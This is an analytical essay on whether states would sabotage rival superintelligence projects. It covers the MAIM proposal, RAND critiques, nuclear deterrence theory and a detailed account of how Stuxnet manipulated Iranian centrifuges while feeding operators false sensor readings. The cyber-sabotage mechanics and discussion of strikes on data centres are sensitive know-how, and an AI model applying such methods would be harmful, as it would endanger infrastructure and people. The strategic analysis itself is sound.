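The United States could also be the country that falls behind. Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, considers this possibility in the CNAS report of August 2026. He assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, without forecasting whether it will arrive, and follows the US-China rivalry from a stage where both countries are pursuing it to one where both have it. He warns that the stages might blur together if AGI's arrival were gradual or hard to observe, which would also make it hard to know when to intervene. He thinks AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but that it doesn't guide AI work in China as it does in Silicon Valley and might never do so.

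Stokes discusses military strikes in the full report but not in the executive summary, which recommends rehearsing an intervention. According to *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), his options are diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic measures, including strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before the AGI is finished.

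Stokes ranks the risks much as the proponents of MAIM do. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. He also says that bombing "would cross a major threshold" in US-China relations, according to press coverage copied by the forum user Hotznplotzn. Wilkins describes the proposal as a plan to simply bomb China's data centers, which is much cruder than Stokes's proposal to rehearse the decision.

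At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. CNAS also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. But Guancha notes that Stokes admitted American intelligence has for decades not been set up to gather technological secrets.

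RAND has already run exercises on a similar crisis, and its *Infinite Potential* covers six of them. In each, participants learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months, and they had to recommend a response to the president. Stokes wants an exercise that focuses on intervention.

His report drew a hostile reaction. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said strikes would risk a war between two nuclear powers, and that attacking data centers over how China might use them in future would be extremely reckless. Guancha, which quotes him, acknowledges that a think tank's report isn't government policy but says openly discussing strikes poisons the atmosphere. It describes the targets as civilian infrastructure and says technological competition is no reason to go to war.

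This falls short of the change in norms that Hendrycks and Khoja expect. It also suggests that their plan for rivals to explain their red lines to each other in advance could be hard to carry out, because Guancha treated even a think tank's discussion of intervention as a threat. Officials might do better in private. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to set up a channel for further talks on AI, and Stokes wants AGI on the agenda.

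## The case that attacks are plausible and hard to keep limited

To keep sabotage limited, governments would have to judge correctly how far a rival's AI has advanced, what the rival intends and how much damage it will tolerate. Several critics of MAIM, most of them at RAND, expect governments to misjudge some of this. They think a frightened state might attack despite the danger of war, and that neither side could be sure where the fighting would stop.

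In March 2025 Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made the main objections in a commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja answered them six months later, and Mueller and Mazarr have both since proposed other ways of preventing an attack.

### What leaders believe

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller says an AI race can cause a war only if it gives some government a motive to use force and that government then decides force is worth the risk. Both conditions depend more on what leaders believe AI can do than on what it can actually do. A government that believed superintelligence would undermine nuclear deterrence could attack even if Fearon is right that deterrence would remain intact.

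Mueller cites the example of Japan, which went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, with disastrous results. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI would feel similarly desperate. The example shows that the prospect of a terrible war doesn't always deter a desperate state, although Japan wasn't attacking a country that already had nuclear weapons.

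Mueller doesn't predict war. He notes that hostility between states is common but war is rare, and he sees no reason for deterrence to work less well over AI unless leaders think AI makes the world much more dangerous. Burdette and Demelash also rated preventive war unlikely in absolute terms. Mueller worries more about small attacks, which are harder to deter because they look safer and cheaper. A small war can grow into a big one, and a victim that traces an attack on AI with military uses may conclude that the attacker is preparing for war.

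If beliefs matter this much, publicity about AI adds to the danger. Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell the military potential of AGI while its rival feels insecure. Governments have limited control over such claims, because AI companies make large promises to attract investment.

### Denial, punishment and reassurance

Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack into denial, punishment and reassurance. Denial covers active defenses, concealment, stronger buildings and software, and spare capacity that lets work continue after an attack. The defender pays for most of this in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is left unprotected, such as a chip factory, a power line or the researchers. Denial also works poorly against cheap attacks. A $10 million cyberattack with only a 2% chance of preventing a $10 billion loss has an expected benefit of $200 million, so it is still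 worth trying if nobody retaliates.

Punishment can cost less, since the United States already pays for armed forces that could fight China. But the threat is hard to make believable, especially against small or deniable attacks. Mueller mentions that a state can make escalation look more likely by placing possible targets near civilians. MAIM's proponents prefer remote sites, which would make an attack less dangerous and might therefore make it more tempting.

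Reassurance means making peace more attractive to the rival. It could include joint development, exchanges of technology or openness about a state's plans for AGI. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals judge actions more than words. Promises also lose their value if a state can break them without penalty, so he prefers benefits that continue only while both sides behave well.

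A state could also reassure its rivals by leaving its AI infrastructure vulnerable to sabotage, as MAIM recommends. Mueller doubts that this would be easy for the United States, whose AI industry is large, partly duplicated and mostly privately owned. Mutual vulnerability works with nuclear weapons because a few warheads do so much damage.

Some of these measures conflict. A state can't maximise both its protection and its vulnerability, and sharing technology may strengthen a rival that later attacks. Mueller sees fewer drawbacks in being able to identify attackers and recover from damage, since neither gives a rival much to fear.

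### Coercion or self-defense

Rehman and his colleagues object that the threat of sabotage is coercive, and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it is self-defense. Their answer is reasonable if a state is making a bid for total dominance and is close to succeeding, but weaker if the threat is further off. Mueller notes that a war to forestall an imminent attack may be legal, but a war to stop a future danger usually isn't. Sabotage under MAIM would normally come before the superintelligence existed, and so before anyone knew whether its builder would use it against other states.

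The self-defense argument also does little to limit the conflict. The victim decides how to respond, and it may regard its data centers as ordinary commercial property. Even if the saboteur sincerely believed it was defending itself, the victim's government could believe the same of itself and retaliate.

### Attacking on poor evidence

The critics' concern about intelligence is harder to answer. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr quotes the commentary's warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's AI work almost to the point of paranoia. Waiting for better evidence would also be risky, because a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent any later attack. A rival that intended to attack would therefore want to do so early, when it had the least evidence to go on.

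In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, Jason Ross Arnold explains why a rival might know so little about a country's AI progress. A rival can track chips and data centers, but a better algorithm or model design may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and senior American officials said it surprised them.

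Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts that intelligence services can't keep up with. At least a dozen American laboratories, some working at several sites, are developing leading models, and Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate. Either government might spread false information to make its program look less advanced. Spying could itself raise tensions, because an agent sent to check on a rival's progress could also steal the secrets needed to overtake that rival.

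Governments could misjudge a rival's AI project in two ways. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence and sabotage a harmless project. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design, and China might get superintelligence first. A government that fears domination will think it much worse to miss a real attempt than to attack by mistake, so it may act on weak evidence.

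An example with invented numbers shows how unreliable intelligence could lead a government to attack harmless AI programs. Suppose 10% of the programs it watches are real bids for dominance. Its intelligence service detects 80% of the real bids but also raises the alarm over 20% of the harmless programs. Out of 1,000 programs, the service would raise 80 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so only 31% of its alarms would be right. If the government considers a missed bid five times as bad as a needless attack, it would attack whenever the chance of a real bid was above one in six, or about 17%. It would therefore act on every alarm, and more than two-thirds of its attacks would be mistakes.

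Arnold adds that each side would know the other was reasoning this way. A state that expected an attack as soon as it looked close to superintelligence might attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but they blame the race to superintelligence. They argue that rivals would spy on each other, misread what they found and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that MAIM at least offers red lines, regular talks and inspections. Barnett and Scher also observe that states could increase visibility to make the arrangement more stable. In the example above, cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 2% would make about 82% of alarms correct.

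That improvement would be difficult to achieve. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, say civilian and military AI are so closely integrated that inspections could expose industrial secrets and military weaknesses. Arnold objects that once AI development becomes less centralised, MAIM relies on AI-assisted verification tools that might not exist until it is too late.

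Sarah Kreps suggests a faster, more transparent race instead. She thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, and that shortening it could make the world more stable. Transparency would help with Arnold's problem, but speed might not, because governments would have less time to check an alarm before acting on it.

### What a state loses by halting

Rehman and his colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that halts its program to avoid sabotage gives up about as much as sabotage would take from it, and it also gives up its chance of winning. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, where Barnett and Scher work, includes a related test in its checklist for deterrence: the threatened harm must exceed what the state could gain by going ahead.

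Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can still make a determined builder slower and more careful. This is true, but they are also conceding that the threat may not stop the race.

The proposal to aim the threat at an intelligence recursion is a better answer. If an attack could destroy data centers that a builder would keep by avoiding a recursion, the builder would lose much less by halting than by being sabotaged.

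The threat of sabotage deters a state from pursuing a forbidden AI project only if the attack would destroy much more than the project itself. If a rival quietly spoils a training run, the state loses little beyond the run, which it would also have given up by halting. Wrecking its data centers does far more damage but is also far more likely to start a war. The mild sabotage that MAIM's proponents hope will keep the conflict small is therefore the least likely to deter.

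### Whether MAIM adds to the danger of the race

Other critics of racing support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that the race itself is dangerous. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among the catastrophic risks from AI, which they define as events that could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. They think such a war is especially plausible if the leading state can't credibly promise not to dominate the others. They conclude that international cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, would be much less risky than racing.

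They model the usual case for racing as a game between two states. If both hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Their argument depends only on the order of the scores.

The danger of preventive war could change that order. Suppose it takes 1.5 points off the score for racing. A state that races alone now gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. It should therefore hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, but it should still race if it expects its rival to race, because it would then get 0.5 instead of nothing. The threat of sabotage could make racing less attractive in the same way, but it could also destroy the trust that mutual restraint requires.

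MAIM wouldn't necessarily make the race safer, even if the race is dangerous without it. MAIM might discourage bids for dominance and keep attacks milder, but it might also make attacks more frequent, because governments would have plans ready and would consider sabotage legitimate. The table compares the race with and without MAIM, using invented numbers.

| | Race without MAIM | Race with MAIM |
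|---|---|---|
| Chance that a state bids for dominance | 60% | 30% |
| Chance that a rival attacks if there is a bid | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that a rival attacks by mistake if there is no bid | 2% | 10% |
| Chance that an attack leads to a major war | 20% | 15% |
| Overall risk of a major war | 3.8% | 4.2% |

Here MAIM halves the chance of a bid and makes each attack less dangerous, but attacks are more common, so the overall risk of war rises slightly. If good inspections kept mistaken attacks at 2%, the risk under MAIM would fall to 3.4%, lower than without it.

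Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that the motives for sabotage come from the race. But they also want governments to become more accepting of sabotage, and some attacks would happen because of MAIM. Whether their proposals reduce the danger overall depends heavily on transparency, which rivals would have to agree on before a crisis.

### Restraint, resilience and riding out the race

Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic that kept the peace in the Cold War, because each side's security would depend on being ready to strike first. He instead proposes a strategy called "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs and would work together on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would gather better intelligence on foreign AI programs and keep investing so that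 it never fell far enough behind to consider desperate measures. Above all, it would make itself harder to cripple by dispersing and defending its AI infrastructure and by preparing the rest of society for cyberattacks and other disasters.

The proposal depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would let one country dominate. OpenAI's figures for its own coding agents only partly fit this expectation. Success varied widely between types of task, as he would expect, but it also rose quickly. Mazarr accepts that a single, obvious threshold could bring back the fear of strategic defeat.

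Parts of his plan also conflict with each other. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and Mueller's point about actions and words suggests that heavy investment in AI would make an American promise of restraint less convincing. Concealing AI facilities would protect them but make it harder for China to tell a harmless program from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily protected race would lead to panic and uncontrolled escalation. Spare capacity and quick repairs avoid much of this problem because a rival can know about them without being able to do much about them.

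Frelinger and Mueller propose an "AGI Rideout" strategy, which depends less on trust. In nuclear planning, to ride out an attack means to absorb it and respond afterwards. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals produced them. The goal is to avoid disaster and keep American options open however AGI develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

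American resilience would reduce the temptation to attack on both sides. China would gain less by sabotaging an industry that could recover quickly, and the United States would have less reason to sabotage China if it expected to cope with a Chinese breakthrough. But American resilience would not make China feel any safer from an American AGI. That motive to attack would weaken only if China had defenses of its own or some reason to trust the United States.

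The strategy would also need the cooperation of the companies that own the data centers. Resilience often reduces efficiency, and Mueller expects the companies to resist that loss unless the government can convince them that they need resilience.

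## Whether nuclear deterrence reaches limited attacks

All three views depend on a guess about how small an attack has to be before the fear of nuclear war stops preventing it. Nuclear weapons plainly help deter an invasion or a nuclear strike, but it is much less clear whether they deter a cyberattack that spoils a training run. Strategists have argued about the general problem since the 1950s, when the United States threatened massive retaliation and critics doubted it would follow through over a minor provocation.

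### Why a nuclear threat against a small attack is hard to believe

An attacker judges a threat by what the victim would want to do after the attack. A victim that answered sabotage with nuclear weapons would risk its own cities over a building. *Arms and Influence* (1966), by the economist Thomas Schelling, argues more generally that many territories aren't worth a war, so a threat to fight for them can look like a bluff.

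West Berlin was an especially hard case because it lay inside East Germany. *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later*, a roundtable on a book by the political scientist Robert Jervis, explains that if the American president used a few nuclear weapons, he would have strong reasons to use many more at once, before the Soviet Union could reply. This made him unlikely to use any, yet the Soviet Union never took the city.

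Data centers at home have a protection that West Berlin lacked. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the same book, Schelling argues that a country has to defend its homeland partly because of what its enemies would conclude if it didn't. If the United States gave up California, it could not convince the Soviet Union that it would fight for Texas. Oceans also set the American homeland apart, because a small war elsewhere can't easily spill over the border. A missile strike on a data center in Virginia would therefore cross about the clearest line in nuclear deterrence.

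A cyberattack crosses that line less visibly. Schelling adds that even a firm commitment has a threshold below which it doesn't operate. For example, a country is unlikely to start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border. He also says the threshold is usually unclear.

A Cold War article in Air & Space Forces Magazine distinguishes deterrence of a direct attack, deterrence of extreme aggression elsewhere, and "tit-for-tat" deterrence, in which the aggressor fears a limited reply. Sabotage of a data center does not fit neatly into any one of these types, because it is a direct attack on the homeland but seems more likely to draw a limited reply than a nuclear one.

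### The stability–instability paradox

The stability–instability paradox, in which a nuclear stalemate makes lesser violence seem safer, depends on each side knowing that the other has no good reason to start a nuclear war.

Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center research institute, traces the idea in *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). The British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart wrote in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely and limited war more likely. Glenn Snyder gave the argument its best-known form in 1965, and Jervis restated it more briefly in 1984. When Krepon reread Snyder's chapter, he found a caveat he had missed: "one could argue precisely the opposite". On that view, fear of nuclear war would discourage small attacks too, because any fighting between nuclear powers might escalate step by step.

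The statistical evidence favours the paradox. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) used a new dataset of nuclear capabilities and found that several measures of nuclear stability were associated with a substantially higher probability of conventional conflict. Soviet and Chinese forces also skirmished on their border although both countries had nuclear weapons, as Jervis noted in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988). India and Pakistan fought in Kargil in 1999, after both had made their nuclear capabilities public. Neither conflict became a nuclear war.

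All of this concerns conventional fighting, but *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, a chapter from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, extends the stability-instability paradox to conflict below the conventional level, which would include sabotage. The paradox assumes that the nuclear balance is stable, however, and a state that sabotages a superintelligence project does so because it expects that balance to break down. The paradox therefore describes early sabotage better than sabotage just before a breakthrough, when neither side could count on the stability that makes limited violence seem safe.

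Krepon also observes that the worst American-Soviet crises came in the first fifteen years of the nuclear competition, before the two sides had worked out tacit rules. He thinks they got through rough periods partly by not taking dangerous risks close to each other's territory. A rivalry over superintelligence would also be new, and sabotaging data centers inside a rival's territory would break that rule.

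### Risks that nobody fully controls

Nuclear weapons might deter a small attack even if no government would choose to use them in response, because a confrontation creates some risk of nuclear war through a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread move. Neither government can remove that risk completely, so the attacker has to consider it whatever the victim seems likely to choose. Schelling (1980) describes this mechanism in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, and calls it a "threat that leaves something to chance".

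Schelling compares the brink of war to a curved slope. Someone who steps onto it may slip despite every effort not to, and the slope steepens so unevenly that nobody can tell how much danger the next step adds. Even a low risk of war may be enough to deter, and it leaves the threatening state better off if deterrence fails. A state that threatens certain war must then fight or back down, whereas one that creates a one-in-twenty chance of war will probably avoid it.

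He lists sabotage in NATO countries among the hostile acts that are too small for massive retaliation and offer no obvious place to fight a limited war. He thinks answering in kind might do little good, so the victim might consider creating a small shared risk of general war. After an attack on its data centers, for example, the United States could put some of its forces on alert. China would see that the situation had become more dangerous even if the United States did not threaten a nuclear strike.

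The argument relies on governments being imperfect. Schelling says a decision in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, which studies are finished and who argues most forcefully. During the Cuban missile crisis, officials told President Kennedy that an American spy plane had strayed over the Soviet Union. According to Jervis, Kennedy replied that there was always somebody "who doesn't get the word".

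Jervis thinks such dangers make leaders cautious, and he cites Alexander George and Richard Smoke's study of failed deterrence, which found that almost all the states that challenged deterrence believed they could calculate the risks and control the unacceptable ones. This is less reassuring about covert cyberattacks, because a government that trusts its hackers may believe it can calculate and control those risks too.

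### How small risks add up

Suppose each round of sabotage and response carries a 2% chance of uncontrolled escalation. Suppose also that the rounds are independent, meaning that each carries the same risk whatever happened in earlier ones. The chance of escalation at some point in n rounds is then

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

which comes to about 18% for ten rounds and 45% for thirty. In one of the earlier illustrations, an attack was worthwhile only if the risk of major war was below 15%. A saboteur with that limit could afford eight rounds.

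A government might not stop after eight rounds, because the risk from those rounds is in the past and a ninth adds only another 2%. If it decides one round at a time, it could keep going until it had taken a total risk that it would have refused at the start.

In practice, the risk in each round would probably depend on earlier rounds. It could rise as the saboteur climbed the escalation ladder or the victim lost patience. If it started at 1% and rose by one percentage point each round, the total risk over ten rounds would be 43%. The risk per round could also fall as each side learned what the other would tolerate. If it started at 2% and halved each round, the total would level off at about 4%.

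The saboteur learns very little from a quiet start about which of these it faces. Schelling compares this to surviving one turn of Russian roulette. Suppose a saboteur thinks it equally likely that its attacks carry no risk and that each carries a 4% risk. After one quiet round, its estimate of the probability that the attacks are dangerous should fall only from 50% to 49%. After thirty, it should still be about 23%.

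### Small steps and natural stopping places

A saboteur could try to make each attack too small to provoke a response, an approach strategists call salami tactics. Schelling gives the example of a child who is told not to go in the water, so he dangles his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and is soon swimming out of sight. He also mentions landlords who get rid of tenants by cutting off the water and electricity, which takes longer than throwing them out but is less likely to start a fight. Sabotage that slowed a project a little each week would work in much the same way.

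*Salami Tactics* (Maass 2021) models a state's decision to use salami tactics. They appeal more when retaliation would have serious downsides, the gains are hard to reverse, each step is easy and the victim's fears of further attacks can be calmed. Sabotage might meet the first three conditions. Its gains would be hard to reverse because a developer that replaces damaged chips still can't recover the lost time. Calming the victim would be much harder, because under MAIM the saboteur wants the developer to expect worse attacks if it continues the project.

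The victim can also exploit an unclear threshold. Schelling suggests that a country with a reputation for occasionally overreacting will tempt fewer people to look for loopholes. He thinks the Soviet Union took risks in Cuba for a long time, apparently unaware that the United States would accept only so much.

Two hostile states can keep a conflict limited without a formal agreement, but Schelling argues that such tacit limits must differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. The armies of the Second World War could tacitly agree to use no poison gas, whereas allowing "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. In Korea, the distinction between nuclear and other weapons held for the same reason, and rivers and coastlines helped to limit the fighting geographically.

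Both sides could recognise some limits on sabotage, such as a rule against physical force or against killing anyone. A rule that sabotage may delay a project by one month but not three would be hard to recognise. Secrecy makes limits harder to recognise, because a saboteur that denies involvement can't openly explain which ones it is observing.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want rivals to explain the escalation ladder to each other before a crisis. But Schelling noticed that a state may refuse to discuss limits because its opponent will be more willing to act if it thinks the conflict can stay small. A builder that relies on fear of war to protect its data centers has that reason to refuse. However, Schelling thinks one side can sometimes establish a limit by announcing it, since the other can hardly avoid hearing.

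MAIM becomes more demanding once a builder has started a forbidden project, because the saboteur must then make the builder stop. Schelling uses the word "compellence" for threats that try to make an opponent act, as distinct from deterrence, which tries to keep it from acting. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, and the opponent complies by doing nothing. Compellence usually means applying pressure until the opponent gives way, so it needs a deadline, a clear demand and a believable assurance that the pressure will end once the opponent complies. A saboteur would have to tell the builder how much of its AI research to stop and by when, and convince it that the sabotage wasn't just an attempt to get ahead.

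### Whether deterrence is the wrong model for cyberspace

Some American scholars think theories of deterrence explain little about most cyber conflict. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017) that a strategy of waiting and threatening punishment doesn't suit cyberspace, because states are in constant contact there. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett developed this into a general account in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), arguing that states mostly use cyber operations to exploit one another's weaknesses and seldom to coerce.

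*Cyber Persistence and National Security* (Fischerkeller, 2023) argues that nuclear security depends on what an adversary believes, while conventional security depends on fitting strategy to whether attack or defense has the advantage. In cyberspace, it argues, security depends on keeping the initiative through continuous campaigns whose effects fall short of the use of force. Each success is a fait accompli, a change the other side discovers only after it has happened.

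If this is right, an intrusion at an AI company is a setback for the state in a continuous contest, and not necessarily a failure of deterrence. The state should close the weakness and look for openings of its own. Minor sabotage of data centers would then be much less likely to cause a crisis than Schelling's slope suggests.

The theory gives MAIM less support than this might imply. It mainly explains exploitation, while sabotage under MAIM is meant to force a government to abandon a project it considers vital. Fischerkeller and colleagues also write about activity below the threshold of what states would regard as armed conflict, so their theory can't settle whether wrecking a leading training site would cross that threshold. States may stay below it partly because they fear armed conflict.

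MAIM also depends on the builder knowing that rivals can sabotage its project. Lindsay and Gartzke argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that states can advertise nuclear weapons but usually have to hide cyberweapons, because a target that learns about one can repair the weakness it exploits. Cyberweapons are therefore more useful for attacks than for threats, and a state might have to disrupt a training run to prove that it could.

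### Preventive war as a commitment problem

Besides escalating by accident, a state may have a rational motive to attack first. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) shows that because war is costly and risky, both sides would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. Fearon argues that rational states fight mainly because they have private information that they are tempted to misrepresent, or because they can't commit to keeping a bargain. He attributes preventive war against a rising rival to this inability to commit.

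Suppose two states share something worth one unit a year for ten years. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war today, and a war would do one unit of damage to each side. War is then worth 5 − 1 = 4 units to either state. An equal split is worth 5, so both should prefer the split.

Now suppose that one of them will build superintelligence within a year, which will raise its chance of winning to 90%. After that, a war would be worth 0.9 × 9 − 1 = 7.1 units to the builder, so it would concede at most 1.9 of the nine remaining units. Even if the builder also handed over all of the first year's unit, its rival could get no more than 2.9 units from peace, compared with 4 from fighting now. The builder would be willing to promise to keep splitting equally, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was stronger.

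Whether an attack pays depends on the size of the shift in power. If superintelligence raised the builder's chance of winning only to 55%, the rival could get at least 4.05 units from peace on the same terms, and an attack would no longer pay. Robert Powell (2006) traces both preventive war and preemptive attack to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops it.

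Nuclear weapons make fighting less attractive by making war more destructive. If each side lost five units in a war, fighting today would be worth nothing to the rival, and the rival would do better to wait. Sabotage makes acting now tempting again, because it might prevent the shift in power without a war.

Fearon's theory can't predict whether a particular act of sabotage would escalate. *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke's reply, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance decides which disputes end in fighting. That is a reason to think about the probability that sabotage would escalate, even if nobody can measure it well.

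### When a small attack is not a limited one

The stability–instability paradox is most convincing when both the violence and the stakes are limited, as they usually are in a border skirmish. In sabotage of a superintelligence project, the stakes could be high even if the violence is limited. A cyberattack might kill nobody and destroy only some computer equipment, yet deprive the victim of what it believed was a decisive lead.

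The victim's view of the attack would depend partly on the saboteur's own program. If the saboteur was far behind and wanted both sides to stop, the victim would lose a prize but keep its independence and its nuclear deterrent. If the saboteur was close behind and kept building, the attack might put it ahead. The victim would then have the commitment problem and might want to strike before the saboteur's advantage became permanent. A saboteur that wanted to keep the conflict small would therefore have good reason to halt its own project too.

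A rival attacks an AI project because it thinks the project will decide the balance of power. If the victim agrees, it has a strong reason to retaliate. If neither believes this, the rival has little reason to attack. Sabotage is therefore most likely to happen and stay limited when the rival thinks its survival is at stake but the victim thinks it has lost only a few months. Those beliefs are compatible, but the delay has to be long enough to reassure the rival and short enough for the victim to tolerate.

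Ordinary skirmishes and cyberattacks usually involve little physical damage and low stakes, so it is hard to tell from them whether victims respond to the damage or the stakes. The most useful cases would be attacks that did little damage to something the victim considered essential to its survival, such as part of its nuclear forces. If victims responded to these about as mildly as to other attacks that did similar damage, the paradox would probably cover AI projects as well, whereas a much harsher response would suggest that it doesn't.

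Researchers could also test this in crisis exercises. They could present every group of officials with the same cyberattack on the same data center, but tell half the groups that the center ran ordinary cloud services and the other half that it was months from producing superintelligence. If only the groups told about superintelligence escalated, the physical size of an attack would be a poor guide to its danger. Records of private deliberations after real attacks would be better evidence than either exercises or governments' declared nuclear policies, which are partly meant to deter.

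For a long campaign, the important evidence is how responses change as attacks are repeated. Steady or milder responses would suggest that states are learning each other's limits, while harsher ones would suggest that each round makes the next more dangerous. But governments avoid attacks that they expect to start a war, so a reassuring record could reflect their caution in choosing targets and would be weak evidence of how a state would respond to an attack on a project it considered decisive.

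## Whether covert cyber sabotage can do enough and stay below war

A state that wanted to slow a rival's AI project without starting a war would probably try covert cyber sabotage first. The best-documented precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. Iran valued its enrichment program highly, but the attack didn't lead to war.

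### How Stuxnet worked

A centrifuge enriches uranium for reactors or bombs by spinning it at very high speed. Iran's standard model, the IR-1, was an obsolete design that often broke. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the control-systems specialist Ralph Langner (2013) explains that Iran made up for this by producing centrifuges faster than they failed. It also built a protection system that isolated a failing machine while the others kept running. Breakages therefore seemed normal, so a saboteur could cause more of them without anyone suspecting an attack.

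Langner found two separate attacks in the code. The earlier one, which existed by 2007, took over the protection system and raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, straining their rotors. It fed the control system recordings of normal sensor readings, so the operators saw nothing wrong.

The later version ran the rotors about a third too fast for fifteen minutes, waited about a month, then slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up to speed. The control software stopped updating during each attack, so any screen that displayed the speed would have kept showing the last normal value. Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard the change in speed if they had taken off their ear protection.

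The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so Stuxnet probably got in on a removable drive that someone had used in an infected computer. The later version spread more easily between Windows computers because it used previously unknown flaws and stolen digital certificates. But these features also made it conspicuous, and it spread far beyond Iran. A little-known Belarusian antivirus company found it in 2010. No antivirus company had understood what the earlier version was, even though someone had submitted a copy to a public virus-checking service in 2007.

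### How much it delayed Iran

The usual estimate that Stuxnet destroyed 1,000 centrifuges comes from indirect evidence. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) inferred it in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* from international inspectors' reports. Iran had replaced about that many machines in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Normally up to 10% of centrifuges failed in a year, so a plant of that size would have lost at most about 220 in three months. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but couldn't confirm that the plant used the equipment the code was written to attack.

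The effect on Iran's nuclear program is harder to judge. Langner puts the setback at two years. Albright's institute later concluded, in a report quoted by Iran Times, that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Barzashka argues in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the attack may even have helped Iran. Her reason, as reported in Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), is that it revealed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The Christian Science Monitor's *The troubling Stuxnet effect*, by contrast, credits Stuxnet with delaying enrichment long enough for diplomats to reach the 2015 nuclear deal.

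Iran's stockpile might have grown faster without Stuxnet, so its growth doesn't prove the attack caused no delay. Albright and colleagues noted that output rose during the months when the centrifuges were breaking but stayed far below what the machines were designed to produce. But Iran's engineers had many other problems, and nobody can observe how the plant would have run without Stuxnet. The evidence is consistent with anything from almost no delay to a delay of about two years.

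Langner thinks the attackers limited the damage on purpose, and that wrecking every working centrifuge at once would not have gained them much more time. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in reserve. Pakistan lost 4,000 to an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb. Repeated, unexplained failures also made Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer (2025), in *Sand in the gears*, consider such friction the essence of sabotage, because the search for a culprit can do as much harm as the broken equipment.

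The political scientist Jon Lindsay gives another reason for the restraint in *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), a published exchange of letters with Kello. He argues that an attack that could achieve nothing without secrecy could not risk being very ambitious. The attack also took years of planning and reconnaissance. The Bush administration reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear program, on top of what its intelligence agencies had already spent on expertise.

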